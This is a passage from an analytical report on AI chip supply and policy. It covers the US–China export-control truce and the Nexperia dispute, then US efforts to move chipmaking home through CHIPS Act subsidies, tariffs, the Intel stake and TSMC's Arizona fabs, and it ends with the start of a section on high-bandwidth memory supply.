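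BIS saw the rule as closing an obvious loophole, and the US Treasury had long used a similar 50% test for financial sanctions. The Chinese government saw it as restricting thousands of companies at once, two weeks after the two countries' negotiators had met in Madrid to calm the trade dispute. According to Mayer Brown, the government's spokesman cited the rule and the risk of diversion among the reasons for the October notices. Notice 61 included its own 50% ownership rule.

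The US government considered the Chinese reply disproportionate because it threatened manufacturers in every country. On 10 October, Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Six detailed notices are hard to write in ten days, so Chinese officials had probably prepared much of the text before they knew about the Affiliates Rule. Their complaint could still be sincere, because the rule may well have prompted them to publish the notices.

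### Nexperia

The Affiliates Rule had its most dramatic effect on Nexperia, a company based in the Netherlands that makes no AI chips. It makes simple diodes and transistors, many of which cost a few cents, and cars contain hundreds of them. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020. The US put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, and because Wingtech owned all of Nexperia, the rule would have restricted Nexperia too.

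The day after BIS released the rule, the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952 to keep Nexperia's production capacity available to Europe. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says the minister acted because Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly transferring assets, money and technology abroad. Morningstar's *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* reports that American officials had warned the Dutch that Nexperia would be blacklisted unless its Chinese owner was removed.

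Both explanations are probably partly true. Some of Nexperia's own directors went to the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which suspended Zhang and placed all but one of the shares under an administrator. The court says the minister's order played no part in its decision. But one of its concerns was that Zhang had changed the company's strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions" (*Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*). The American rule was therefore part of the background even to an independent court case.

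China responded in early October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. About 70% of the company's shipments came from a single plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Honda soon cut production at a factory in Canada. China eased the block in November after its deal with the United States, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November.

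The court's measures remained in force, however, and Nexperia split. Its Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plants, which found other suppliers. The rest of the group is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. *Court orders probe into governance at Nexperia* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that the court ordered an investigation in February 2026, which will also look at the company's dealings with the Dutch government over how to appear less Chinese.

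Courts in China and the Netherlands are now working against each other. Wingtech sued in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and to regain control of Nexperia, and that court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and others in the Netherlands. On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its Chinese claims and stop obstructing the business, or face fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues the ruling has no legal effect in China. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed managers may now ask investors about buying a stake, though they say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's stake.

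The case matters for AI chips because AI servers also contain many cheap parts, and a government can gain leverage from a part that costs a few cents if the buyer has no approved substitute. Lifting the measures also did not undo their effects. By the end of November 2025, the United States had suspended the Affiliates Rule, the Dutch minister had suspended his order and China had eased its block, but a year later Nexperia was still, in practice, two companies.

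### What each side suspended

Negotiators worked out a truce in Kuala Lumpur in late October 2025, and Trump and Xi confirmed it in South Korea days later. The United States halved a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and both countries suspended new port fees on each other's ships. China also promised to buy American soybeans. The table shows the export controls the two countries suspended, each for about a year at first.

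| Measure | First suspended until | Now suspended until | What still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 | Restrictions on the listed companies themselves |
| China's six notices of October 2025 | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 | Licences for the seven rare earths controlled since April 2025 |
| China's restrictions on 16 American entities | November 2026 | About 10 January 2027 | Exporters must apply for a licence |
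| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 | Ordinary licences, and a ban on sales to the American military |

None of these suspensions lapsed in November 2026. BIS extended its own in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). The Chinese ministry announced its first extensions on 9 November, leaving no gap, as Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) points out. It announced the metals extension on 24 November, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The metals suspension expires 17 days after the others, so China could let the October notices take effect again in January and still have the metals ban available as a further measure.

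Suspending a control also does not always remove the need for a license. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), exporters selling to the 16 American entities must still apply to the ministry, which will license applicants that meet its requirements. Officials now decide on each order instead of prohibiting all sales. They can delay licenses without announcing anything, and a foreign government would struggle to prove that they had broken the truce.

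The US commitments were also narrow. The truce left US controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines unchanged and did not stop the government from adding new ones.

### The Shenzhen summit

BIS tested that last point on 15 November, six days after the extensions, when it released its rule on data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen on 19 November for their third meeting of the year.

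The meeting was friendly. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Chinese account of the talks included promises of an action plan for "strategic stability" and more cooperation on AI and drug control. A new Board of Trade, which the two leaders had agreed on earlier in the year, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November. It is meant to oversee tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, but China Money Network noted that the first official accounts gave no start date for the cuts.

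The summit settled nothing on export controls, and EconoTimes reported no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. The joint declaration that Trump and Xi signed with Vladimir Putin dealt mainly with other subjects, such as nuclear risk and the United Nations. The truce was still due to expire on 10 January. Trump seemed to distinguish between the most advanced chips, which he would keep from China, and weaker ones that American companies could continue to sell there, but that was already his policy.

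China has responded to the data-centre rule with restraint so far. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States did not resolve the matter. But nine days after the rule came out, it extended the suspension of its metals ban, although letting the suspension expire would have been an easy way to retaliate. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that Chinese officials blame the rule on divisions inside the American administration and see Trump as their "best option". If so, punishing the United States as a whole would weaken the person they most want to deal with. They may also be holding back so that they can use the threat of retaliation as leverage before the two leaders' next meeting, expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

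### Governance or a pause?

The truce can reasonably be called a form of governance. Each government can read the other's official notices to see whether a rule is suspended, which is far easier than counting smuggled chips. Each also has something to lose if it breaks the truce. The truce has survived its first expiry date and, so far, a major new American chip rule. Few other arrangements in the AI chip trade have lasted a year without one side rewriting them.

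But the truce doesn't settle any of the questions behind the rules, such as how much of a company a blacklisted owner may hold, or how much Chinese material a Japanese magnet must contain before China can regulate it. The two governments aren't using the time to answer them either. BIS states in its extension notice that it did not consider the public comments it received on the Affiliates Rule and left them for a later rulemaking. In Sabel and Zeitlin's terms, this is bargaining rather than an experiment, because nobody is learning whether either rule would work.

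Japanese magnet makers, Dutch toolmakers and the carmakers that ran out of Nexperia's parts have the most at stake in the truce, but no say in whether the two governments extend it. The latest extension was for about nine weeks. An advanced processor spends about three to four months in the fab, before packaging and testing, so a company that started one on the day of the extension could not know which rules would apply when it delivered. The sensible response is to hold more stock and pay for a second source, and coalitions such as Pax Silica are trying to help companies do that. Those efforts reduce China's leverage over time, which gives Chinese officials some reason to use it sooner.

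"Pause" is therefore the better word, at least until the Board of Trade or a similar body takes up the rules themselves. If nobody acts, both sets of rules return automatically. The *China* entry for Notice 61 in Global Trade Alert's database of trade measures already lists 11 January 2027 as the notice's starting date.

Another extension seems likely, since neither leader appears to want a fight. The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) quotes Ryan Hass, a former White House adviser on China, as saying that the Chinese want to prolong "this fragile stability" for as long as they can. The annual defence bill may pose a harder problem. Trump can suspend the Affiliates Rule because BIS wrote it, but the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act would be statutes, which he could not suspend in return for rare earths unless Congress had let him.

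## Moving chip factories to the United States: TSMC and Intel

The US government uses export controls to keep chips and chipmaking machines from a rival. It also worries about its own supply, because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors in Taiwan. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. A war or blockade could cut American companies off from nearly all new AI chips.

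American officials have tried three ways to get leading-edge chips made in the United States. Congress offered subsidies in 2022. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted subsidies already promised to Intel into a government shareholding, and in January 2026 it began taxing some chip imports. By December 2026 TSMC was making chips in volume at one fab in Arizona, using a process two generations behind its best in Taiwan, and had just broken ground on a fifth fab there.

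### The CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 set aside $52.7 billion for the chip industry, about $39 billion of it for factories and most of the rest for research. Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2025) lists similar subsidy programmes in the European Union, Japan and South Korea, and warns that a fab takes years, billions of dollars and a highly skilled workforce wherever it is built.

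The Commerce Department and TSMC announced a proposed grant of up to $6.6 billion in April 2024, when TSMC was planning to spend $65 billion in Arizona. Intel's award was up to $7.9 billion, plus about $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the American military. The department paid in instalments as companies reached construction and production milestones.

The money came with other conditions. Recipients could not spend it on dividends or share buybacks, and those with large awards had to share part of any unexpectedly high profits with the government. The strictest condition concerned China. For ten years a recipient may not significantly expand chipmaking there or in a few other countries, on these terms:

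- An existing fab for advanced chips may add no more than 5% to its capacity.
- An existing fab for older kinds of chip, which for processors means 28 nanometres or above, may add up to 10%.
- A new fab for older chips is allowed only if at least 85% of its output goes into products for the local market.

A company whose advanced Chinese fab handles 40,000 wafers a month could therefore add only 2,000. If it added more, the Commerce Department could reclaim the whole grant. The limit affects TSMC, which has a fab in Nanjing.

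The department did not sign its final grant contracts with TSMC and Intel until November 2024, more than two years after the act. Even with a grant, Intel was struggling and has delayed its first Ohio fab from 2025 to 2030 or 2031. But because the department paid by milestone, it had not paid for unbuilt factories.

The act's tax credit is probably worth more than its grants, though it gets less attention. It originally refunded 25% of the cost of a chip factory and its equipment, with no limit. In July 2025 Congress raised the rate to 35% for plants that start operating after 2025, and kept a rule that construction must begin by the end of 2026. TSMC now plans to spend $265 billion. If half of that qualified at the higher rate, the credit would be worth about $46 billion, seven times TSMC's grant. The deadline may also help explain why TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab on 4 December.

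### The chip tariff

The Commerce Department must investigate how imports affect national security before a president can impose a tariff on them under Section 232 (Council on Foreign Relations, *A Guide to Trump’s Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps*). The department began investigating chips in April 2025, which led to the 25% tariff of January 2026. The US government collects its share of H200 sales to China through this tariff.

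The tariff has little effect on most other imports because it covers only a narrow range of advanced processors and exempts those for American data centres. In *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, Hsiao (2026) found that importers paid almost none of it on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units they brought into the country in the first half of 2026. A 25% tariff on all of those units would have cost importers about $36 billion, nearly as much as the CHIPS Act set aside for factories.

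The exemption is hard to remove because Amazon, Google and Microsoft would bear much of the cost, and the administration wants them to build AI data centres in the United States as fast as they can. The Commerce Department was due to review the market for data-centre chips by 1 July so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. It had published nothing by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). *US considers sweeping new tariffs on foreign semiconductors* (Ramesh, 2026) reported that officials were then considering new duties on consumer electronics and servers.

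In September, Commerce Secretary Lutnick promised a "targeted" tariff. According to *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026), companies that manufactured in the United States could get relief, and others should expect to pay. But Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that he would exempt companies that *commit* to American manufacturing. The difference matters a lot because a company can commit quickly and then take five years to build a fab.

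The wider tariff had apparently still not been imposed by early December. After the ceremony in Arizona, Trump warned that companies without American plants could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry (Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*). His trade officials were also preparing duties on countries they accused of having too much factory capacity, including South Korea. They cited South Korea's share of the memory market as evidence, but the proposed duties excluded chips because Section 232 already covered them (안 (2026), in the South Korean newspaper ETNews).

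A tariff is a poor way to move chip production to the United States quickly. No TSMC plant there makes 3-nanometre chips yet, so a tax on importing them would raise prices at once but could not shift production to Arizona before late 2027. The administration has responded by threatening a tariff and offering exemptions to companies that are building plants there.

### The agreement with Taiwan

The United States and Taiwan worked out such exemptions in January 2026. They have no formal diplomatic relations, so their unofficial representative offices signed the agreement. Its main terms were:

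- **Investment.** Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in American chip, AI and energy projects. Lutnick said that this included $100 billion TSMC had promised in March 2025.
- **Credit.** Taiwan's government would guarantee up to another $250 billion of lending to help its companies, especially smaller suppliers, set up in the United States.
- **General tariff.** The American tariff on most Taiwanese goods would fall from 20% to no more than 15%.
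- **Chip allowances.** A Taiwanese company building a fab in the United States could import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity of that fab without paying Section 232 duties during an approved construction period. Once the fab was finished, the allowance would fall to 1.5 times its capacity.

Suppose a company is building a fab that will process 20,000 wafers a month.

| Wafers a month | During construction | After completion |
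|---|---|---|
| Made in the United States | 0 | 20,000 |
| Imported free of the duty | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Total free of the duty | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The allowance shrinks by as much as the new fab produces, so the company can supply its American customers with the same quantity throughout. If the chips on each wafer were worth $20,000 and a 25% tariff applied to all of them, the allowance would save the company $250 million a month during construction. A company could therefore be tempted to announce a large fab and build it slowly. The only safeguard is that American officials must approve the construction period.

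At present the allowance saves very little, because chips for data centres are exempt. It protects against a tariff that Trump has threatened but not imposed. TSMC's customers are usually the importers, and the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the administration planned to let TSMC pass its allowance on to them. TSMC, which already decides which American companies get scarce chips, would then also decide which of them avoided the tariff.

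The general tariff rate ended after the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency powers law Trump had used for such tariffs did not authorise them. The administration replaced them with a temporary 10% tariff, which expired on 24 July, and then put a 10% tariff on certain Taiwanese products under a different law. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said that even this rate was not final, because it depended on another American investigation (Focus Taiwan (2026), in *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final*). Taiwan has also been slow to do what it agreed to. In July its planned tariff changes for American-made cars were stuck in the legislature (Shu (2026), in *Taiwan-US tariff talks stall as July 24 deadline threatens auto supply chains*).

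The investment pledges have kept growing regardless. TSMC added $100 billion in July, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits to the agreement. In September, Lutnick said he expected another $20–30 billion from Taiwan (Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026)). Taiwan's economics ministry put the figure at $20 billion, mostly from chip companies, their suppliers and makers of AI servers (Taipei Times' *Taiwan firms plan new US investment* (2026)).

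### The government's stake in Intel

Intel is the only American company that develops its own leading-edge manufacturing processes, but it had fallen behind TSMC and was losing money. On 7 August 2025 Trump called on its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past investments in China. On 22 August Intel announced that the US government would become one of its largest shareholders.

The government received 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of Intel, at $20.47 each, about 17% below that day's closing price of $24.80. It paid the $8.9 billion total with money it had already committed to Intel, made up of $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave. Intel put 158.7 million of the shares in escrow, to be released as it received the Secure Enclave payments.

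The government also got warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a fixed price. It may buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each within five years, but only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%. At Intel's share price in early November 2026, about $55, the government would gain about $8.5 billion by using them, at the expense of the other shareholders. This makes it costly for Intel to sell the factories, which is presumably the purpose.

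The government is formally a passive investor. It has no board seat or special right to information, and it must vote with the board on most matters, according to 中财网's *美国政府267亿投30家公司 英特尔持股已值420亿* (2026).

The stake has done well as an investment, though its value has swung widely. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) puts it at about $61 billion on 22 June 2026 and about $24 billion on 6 November. Even the lower figure is $15 billion more than the government gave up. An ordinary grant would have given taxpayers no such gain, which is the best argument for the deal.

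The share deal is a weaker way to get factories built than the grant it replaced. In exchange for the shares, the Commerce Department dropped the milestones attached to Intel's ordinary grants, profit-sharing, and its right to reclaim money already paid. It kept the limits on buybacks and on expansion in certain countries. Intel therefore got its money sooner and no longer had to finish a particular fab to earn it.

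Intel has made progress, but it is hard to attribute this to the government's stake in the company. In late 2025 Intel began volume production in Arizona on its 18A process, which is roughly comparable to the 2-nanometre process that TSMC was then introducing in Taiwan. Intel had built and equipped that fab before the government owned any shares. The first chips made on 18A were also Intel's own PC processors, which do not reduce Nvidia's dependence on TSMC.

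### Regulator, customer and owner

The Commerce Department owns the shares. It also runs the Section 232 investigations and includes BIS, which decides whether Intel may sell controlled chips to Chinese customers. Each $1 increase in Intel's share price adds $433 million to the value of the government's holding. If Lutnick proposed a tariff that spared Intel and hit Samsung, nobody outside could tell whether he was protecting national security or the government's investment. The passive terms restrict how the government votes its shares, but not how it regulates Intel or its competitors.

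The government is also Intel's customer, so the high prices that would benefit it as a shareholder would make military chips more expensive for the Defense Department. Intel warned investors in August 2025 that the government's stake might harm its business abroad, where it earned 76% of its revenue, because foreign governments could respond with rules or subsidies of their own.

The Trump administration's share purchases have little outside supervision. The 2008 rescue of banks and carmakers came with a special inspector general and regular reports to Congress. 中财网 notes that the share purchases have no comparable arrangement, although the administration had spent about $26.7 billion on 30 such deals by July 2026.

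Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is suing the company's board and the Commerce Department. Documents from the case suggest that officials told Intel the government's 10% stake was not negotiable, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). *Trump Team's Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court* (Rosciglione, 2026) describes the pressure as an ultimatum. The court has yet to decide whether anyone broke the law. Subsidies are less attractive to companies if the next administration can change the terms, and the Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that TSMC executives had discussed giving back their grants if the government asked for shares.

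### What TSMC has built in Arizona

TSMC chose Phoenix in 2020, when it planned to spend $12 billion (Faisal, 2026, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab*). It now plans 12 plants for making and packaging chips, and a research centre. The table is based on TSMC's own targets, with equipment dates from Chen (2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*).

| Fab | Process | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production in Arizona | Progress |
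|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | N4 (4-nanometre class) | 2022 | Late 2024 | Making chips at a profit |
| Second | N3 (3-nanometre) | Late 2022 | Second half of 2027 | Building finished in 2025, equipment due from late 2026 |
| Third | N2 (2-nanometre) and A16, its successor | Late 2025 for N2 | By the end of the decade | Equipment due from September 2027 |
| Fourth | N2 and A16 | Late 2025 for N2 | No date | Early site work |
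| Fifth | Not specified | – | No date | Ground broken on 4 December 2026 |

TSMC's schedule in Arizona has slipped, though less than Intel's in Ohio. In December 2022, TSMC expected its second fab to start making 3-nanometre chips in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) explains that a finished building still needs equipment, a production line that consistently makes working chips, and customers who have tested their designs on it.

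TSMC does not publish the first fab's output. Apple says that the fab is making more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026. If all of them were the size of an iPhone processor, each wafer would yield about 500 working chips, and Apple would need about 17,000 wafers a month. Many of the chips are probably smaller, so the actual number of wafers is likely to be lower. TSMC's original plan in 2020 was for 20,000 wafers a month, so Apple may be using much of the fab's capacity.

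Nvidia would need relatively few Arizona wafers to produce many AI chips. Its Blackwell chips use a 4-nanometre process that the first fab can run, and in October 2025 Nvidia showed the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona. About 60 Blackwell dies fit on a wafer and each B200 uses two, so 5,000 wafers a month would be enough for up to 150,000 B200s a month, before allowing for defects. But Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses a 3-nanometre process, which won't be available in Arizona until the second half of 2027.

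These dies must be packaged with memory before they can work as AI chips. TSMC does that work in Taiwan, so a processor made in Phoenix must be shipped there to become part of a B200. TSMC began early construction of an Arizona packaging plant in 2026, and one of its executives, Kevin Zhang, said in April that it aimed to have CoWoS packaging there before 2029 (Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026)). Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant nearby that it expects to open in early 2028. Until then, if Taiwan were blockaded, hardly anyone could package the processors made in Arizona.

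Meanwhile, TSMC is adding much more packaging capacity in Taiwan. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how the company is turning sugarcane fields in Chiayi county into one of the world's largest packaging sites. The Arizona plant may end the need to ship some chips to Taiwan without much reducing the world's dependence on Taiwanese packaging.

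Making chips in Arizona costs more than in Taiwan, but probably by less than people once feared. Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, said in July 2025 that her company paid between 5% and 20% more for chips made there. The research firm TechInsights estimated that processing a wafer costs less than 10% more, because machines cost the same everywhere and wages are a tiny part of the total. But TSMC's finance chief said in 2023 that construction could cost four to five times as much as in Taiwan.

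### Pledges and causes

On 4 December, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, appeared with Trump in Phoenix and announced an additional $100 billion investment. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reported it as new money, and Trump said the total was now $365 billion. TSMC then told Reuters that Wei had meant the $100 billion he announced in July, and that the total was still $265 billion. A White House official still repeated the higher figure (凤凰网, *台积电否认对美追加1000亿美元投资*, 2026), as did a White House statement the next day (EconoTimes, *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona*, 2026). The disputed amount is almost twice the CHIPS Act budget for the chip industry. Because TSMC and the White House disagree on the size of the pledge, wafers produced and dates met are better measures of progress.

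The three instruments also differ in what they ask of a company.

| | Subsidy | Tariff | Shareholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Importers and their customers | Other shareholders, whose part of the company shrinks |
| What earns the benefit | Building and equipping a fab | Building one, or promising to | Handing over shares |
| What officials can check | Spending and milestones | Imports, and less easily a company's plans | The value of the shares |
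| How the government can undo it | By reclaiming money after a breach | By proclamation, at any time | By selling the shares |

It is difficult to say which administration's policies led TSMC to invest in the United States, because its planned investment grew after the policies of both. The company chose Arizona before Congress passed the CHIPS Act. Its plan grew to $40 billion four months after the act, to $65 billion with the grant in 2024, to $165 billion in March 2025 while Trump was threatening chip tariffs, and to $265 billion six months after the agreement with Taiwan.

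AI demand was growing over the same period, so TSMC would have needed many new fabs somewhere. According to 東森美洲電視's *台積電鳳凰城P5動土* (2026), Wei opened his Phoenix speech by telling customers he had no more chips to offer them. Demand can explain why TSMC is building so much, but not why it is building in Arizona, where construction costs much more. The tax credit closes part of that gap and the tariff threat makes staying away more expensive, but the Intel stake gave TSMC no reason to build. The tariff threat probably had more influence on when TSMC announced its plans and how large it made them sound, since the tariff itself has hardly affected its customers.

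American policies can also work against each other. Lee reports that Solidigm, SK Hynix's memory subsidiary, dropped a $45 billion project in New York after its parent failed to get American licences to equip a plant in China.

### How much should move?

American officials have named several targets that measure different things. Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under Biden, wanted the United States to make about 20% of the *world's* leading-edge processors by 2030. In September 2025 Lutnick proposed that the country should make half of the chips *Americans use*. In January 2026 he spoke of moving 40% of *Taiwan's* chip supply chain to the United States. Cheng, the Taiwanese vice premier, replied in February that this was "impossible", because the supply chain had taken decades to build. TSMC expected in 2025 that about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips would eventually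 be in Arizona.

Trump's view starts from the complaint that Taiwan "took" the American chip industry. An American scholar rejects this claim in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan, U.S. are semiconductor partners, not rivals* (2026). The scholar has the better case, because TSMC mainly makes chips that American companies design, and Nvidia might never have become so large if it had needed to pay for its own fabs.

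Those customers mostly want more chips and a second place to get them. A price increase of 5–20% is easier for them to accept than a year without chips. AMD has tested fifth-generation EPYC server processors made in Phoenix. It plans to use the 2-nanometre process there for the sixth generation, which it already sells, and has said it will later use the A14 process there. The heads of AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm attended the ceremony in December, but Jensen Huang did not.

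TSMC wants to keep both these customers and its profits. In 2025 it told investors that its foreign fabs would reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and by three to four later. It can afford that because its gross margin is around 60%. But it has to divide its experienced engineers between Phoenix and Taiwan, where its research teams and newest processes are.

### Taiwan's limits on exporting processes

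Taiwan's government wants TSMC to keep its best technology at home, and it has legal means to enforce this. Since 2022, illegally passing trade secrets in "national core key technologies" to a foreign power has carried a prison sentence of up to 12 years. These technologies include manufacturing processes at 14 nanometres and below. In 2025 the legislature strengthened the government's power to block large investments abroad on security grounds. Electronics360's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025) noted that tighter controls on exporting advanced processes were coming.

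Late that year, officials described their policy as "N-2", which requires TSMC's foreign fabs to stay two generations behind its best process in Taiwan. The first Arizona fab clearly complies, since its N4 process belongs to the 5-nanometre generation and TSMC has since moved on to 3 and then 2 nanometres in Taiwan.

Whether the second fab complies with N-2 is less clear, because it depends on how officials count generations. The fab is due to start making 3-nanometre chips in late 2027, before TSMC plans to introduce A14 in Taiwan in 2028. If officials count only the major generations, Taiwan will then be at 2 nanometres and Arizona only one generation behind. If they also count A16, Arizona will be two behind and within the rule. The same problem will come up when the third fab starts making 2-nanometre chips. This ambiguity leaves Taiwan's government room to approve what TSMC and the Americans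 have already agreed.

When TSMC raised its U.S. investment pledge in July 2026, Taiwan's government repeated that the company's most advanced technology would stay in Taiwan, according to a headline shown alongside Focus Taiwan's *AIT welcomes TSMC's additional US$100 billion U.S. investment pledge* (2026). The article itself reports that the American representative in Taipei called the pledge a sign of confidence in relations. Both governments could be pleased because TSMC was promising many U.S. fabs, none of which would get its newest process first.

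### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan see the chip industry as protection against China, an idea the journalist Craig Addison popularized in his book *Silicon Shield* (2001). According to this idea, China would hesitate to attack because its economy needs Taiwanese chips, and the United States would defend Taiwan because it needs them too. If this is right, each fab built in Arizona makes Taiwan a little less safe by reducing American dependence on Taiwanese chips.

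Estimates of a war's cost partly support the idea. Bloomberg Economics calculated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion in its first year. China would lose almost 17% of its GDP and the United States almost 7%, with the loss of chips a major reason. China also could not expect to capture TSMC's fabs in working order, because they depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers.

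Critics reply that governments don't always put their economies first. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite the sanctions it could expect, and China's leaders regard Taiwan as a question of national unity. The United States also has reasons besides chips to support Taiwan. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979, eight years before TSMC existed, and Taiwan's position between Japan and the Philippines would matter to the American navy even if the island made no chips.

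Export controls have also weakened the Chinese half of the shield, because they already keep Huawei and many other Chinese companies from ordering AI chips from TSMC. A war would still cut China off from many ordinary chips, but it can increasingly make those itself. China therefore has less to lose from the destruction of TSMC's best fabs than it did ten years ago. Its planners might even see an advantage in it, because American AI companies would suffer more than Chinese ones.

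Lutnick has disputed the idea that American dependence on Taiwan's chips protects Taiwan. In September 2025 he asked how the United States could protect Taiwan if it had to get nearly all its chips from there during a war, and argued that it would be better able to help if it made half of them itself. His argument has some merit, because a president who feared losing the chip supply might press Taiwan to make concessions to China before a war began. But it assumes that the United States would stay committed to Taiwan after it stopped needing the island's chips, and a president with plenty of chips from Arizona might decide that Taiwan was no longer worth the risk.

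The historical record doesn't show whether Taiwan's chip industry deters a Chinese invasion. China has not invaded since TSMC became indispensable, but it did not invade in the decades before that either. It has held several large military exercises around Taiwan since 2022, when the world's dependence on Taiwanese chips was at its height, so that dependence has not prevented intimidation.

The fabs in Arizona will not reduce American dependence on Taiwan much before 2030. Even if TSMC reached its 30% target, a war would still cut American companies off from most of their newest chips, and the research that produces each new process would still be in Taiwan. The fabs affect Taiwan's bargaining with the United States sooner. Taiwan has promised fabs in the United States in exchange for lower tariffs and import allowances. A court struck down the legal basis for the tariff rate within weeks,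 and the allowances protect against a tariff that may never come, whereas TSMC will find it much harder to reverse its investment in a fab.

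## High-bandwidth memory: Korean factories and scarce supply

A processor from TSMC's fabs in Taiwan or Arizona cannot work as an AI chip without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is scarce. In October 2026 SK Hynix said customers wanted more than twice as much as it could supply. The US government affects this market by limiting what Korean memory plants in China may buy and by keeping HBM from Chinese chipmakers. But SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron decide who gets most of the world's supply, through private contracts that usually last five years.

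### Why memory limits the number of AI chips

HBM is a stack of DRAM, the working memory in every phone and computer. Micron says that HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's H200, needs about three times as much silicon as ordinary DRAM to store the same amount of data, and that the ratio rises with each generation. A fab that switches to HBM therefore makes less memory overall, and a company that wants more of both has to build new fabs. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, blamed slow construction on permits, energy supply and a shortage of skilled workers. He told investors in June that he had no "line of sight" to when supply would catch up, according to the transcript in Platform Aeronaut's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026).

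Chip designers have begun to put less memory in each chip so that they can make more chips. Some SK Hynix customers, reportedly including Nvidia, are moving from stacks of 12 dies to stacks of 8 (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Suppose an AI chip has eight stacks, as Nvidia's Rubin does, and each die holds 3 gigabytes. Then 9,600 dies are enough for 100 chips with 288 gigabytes each if stacks have 12 dies, or 150 chips with 192 gigabytes each if they have 8. SK Hynix expects denser dies in the next generation to make up much of the difference in memory per chip.

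The three suppliers' positions are changing quickly. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, Samsung's share of HBM revenue rose by 12 percentage points and SK Hynix's fell by 8, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). The research firm Bernstein, cited in the same article, estimates that Samsung took the lead in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM sales to SK Hynix's $7.6 billion. This estimate is rough because Bernstein derived it from regional export statistics.

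If Bernstein is right, HBM brought in only about 12% of Samsung's DRAM revenue that quarter and 14% of SK Hynix's. Ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that it has been more profitable than HBM, so AI chip designers have to outbid buyers of ordinary server memory, many of whom are also building AI data centres. Micron said in September that higher HBM prices for 2027 had narrowed the gap in margins (鲍, 2026, *美光电话会*).

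### Korean factories in China

In Xi'an, Samsung makes NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash in Dalian. By common estimates, Xi'an produces more than a third of Samsung's flash, and Wuxi produces about 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM. HBM is made mainly in South Korea, but if the Wuxi plant had to close, SK Hynix would face pressure to use its Korean fabs for ordinary DRAM instead of HBM.

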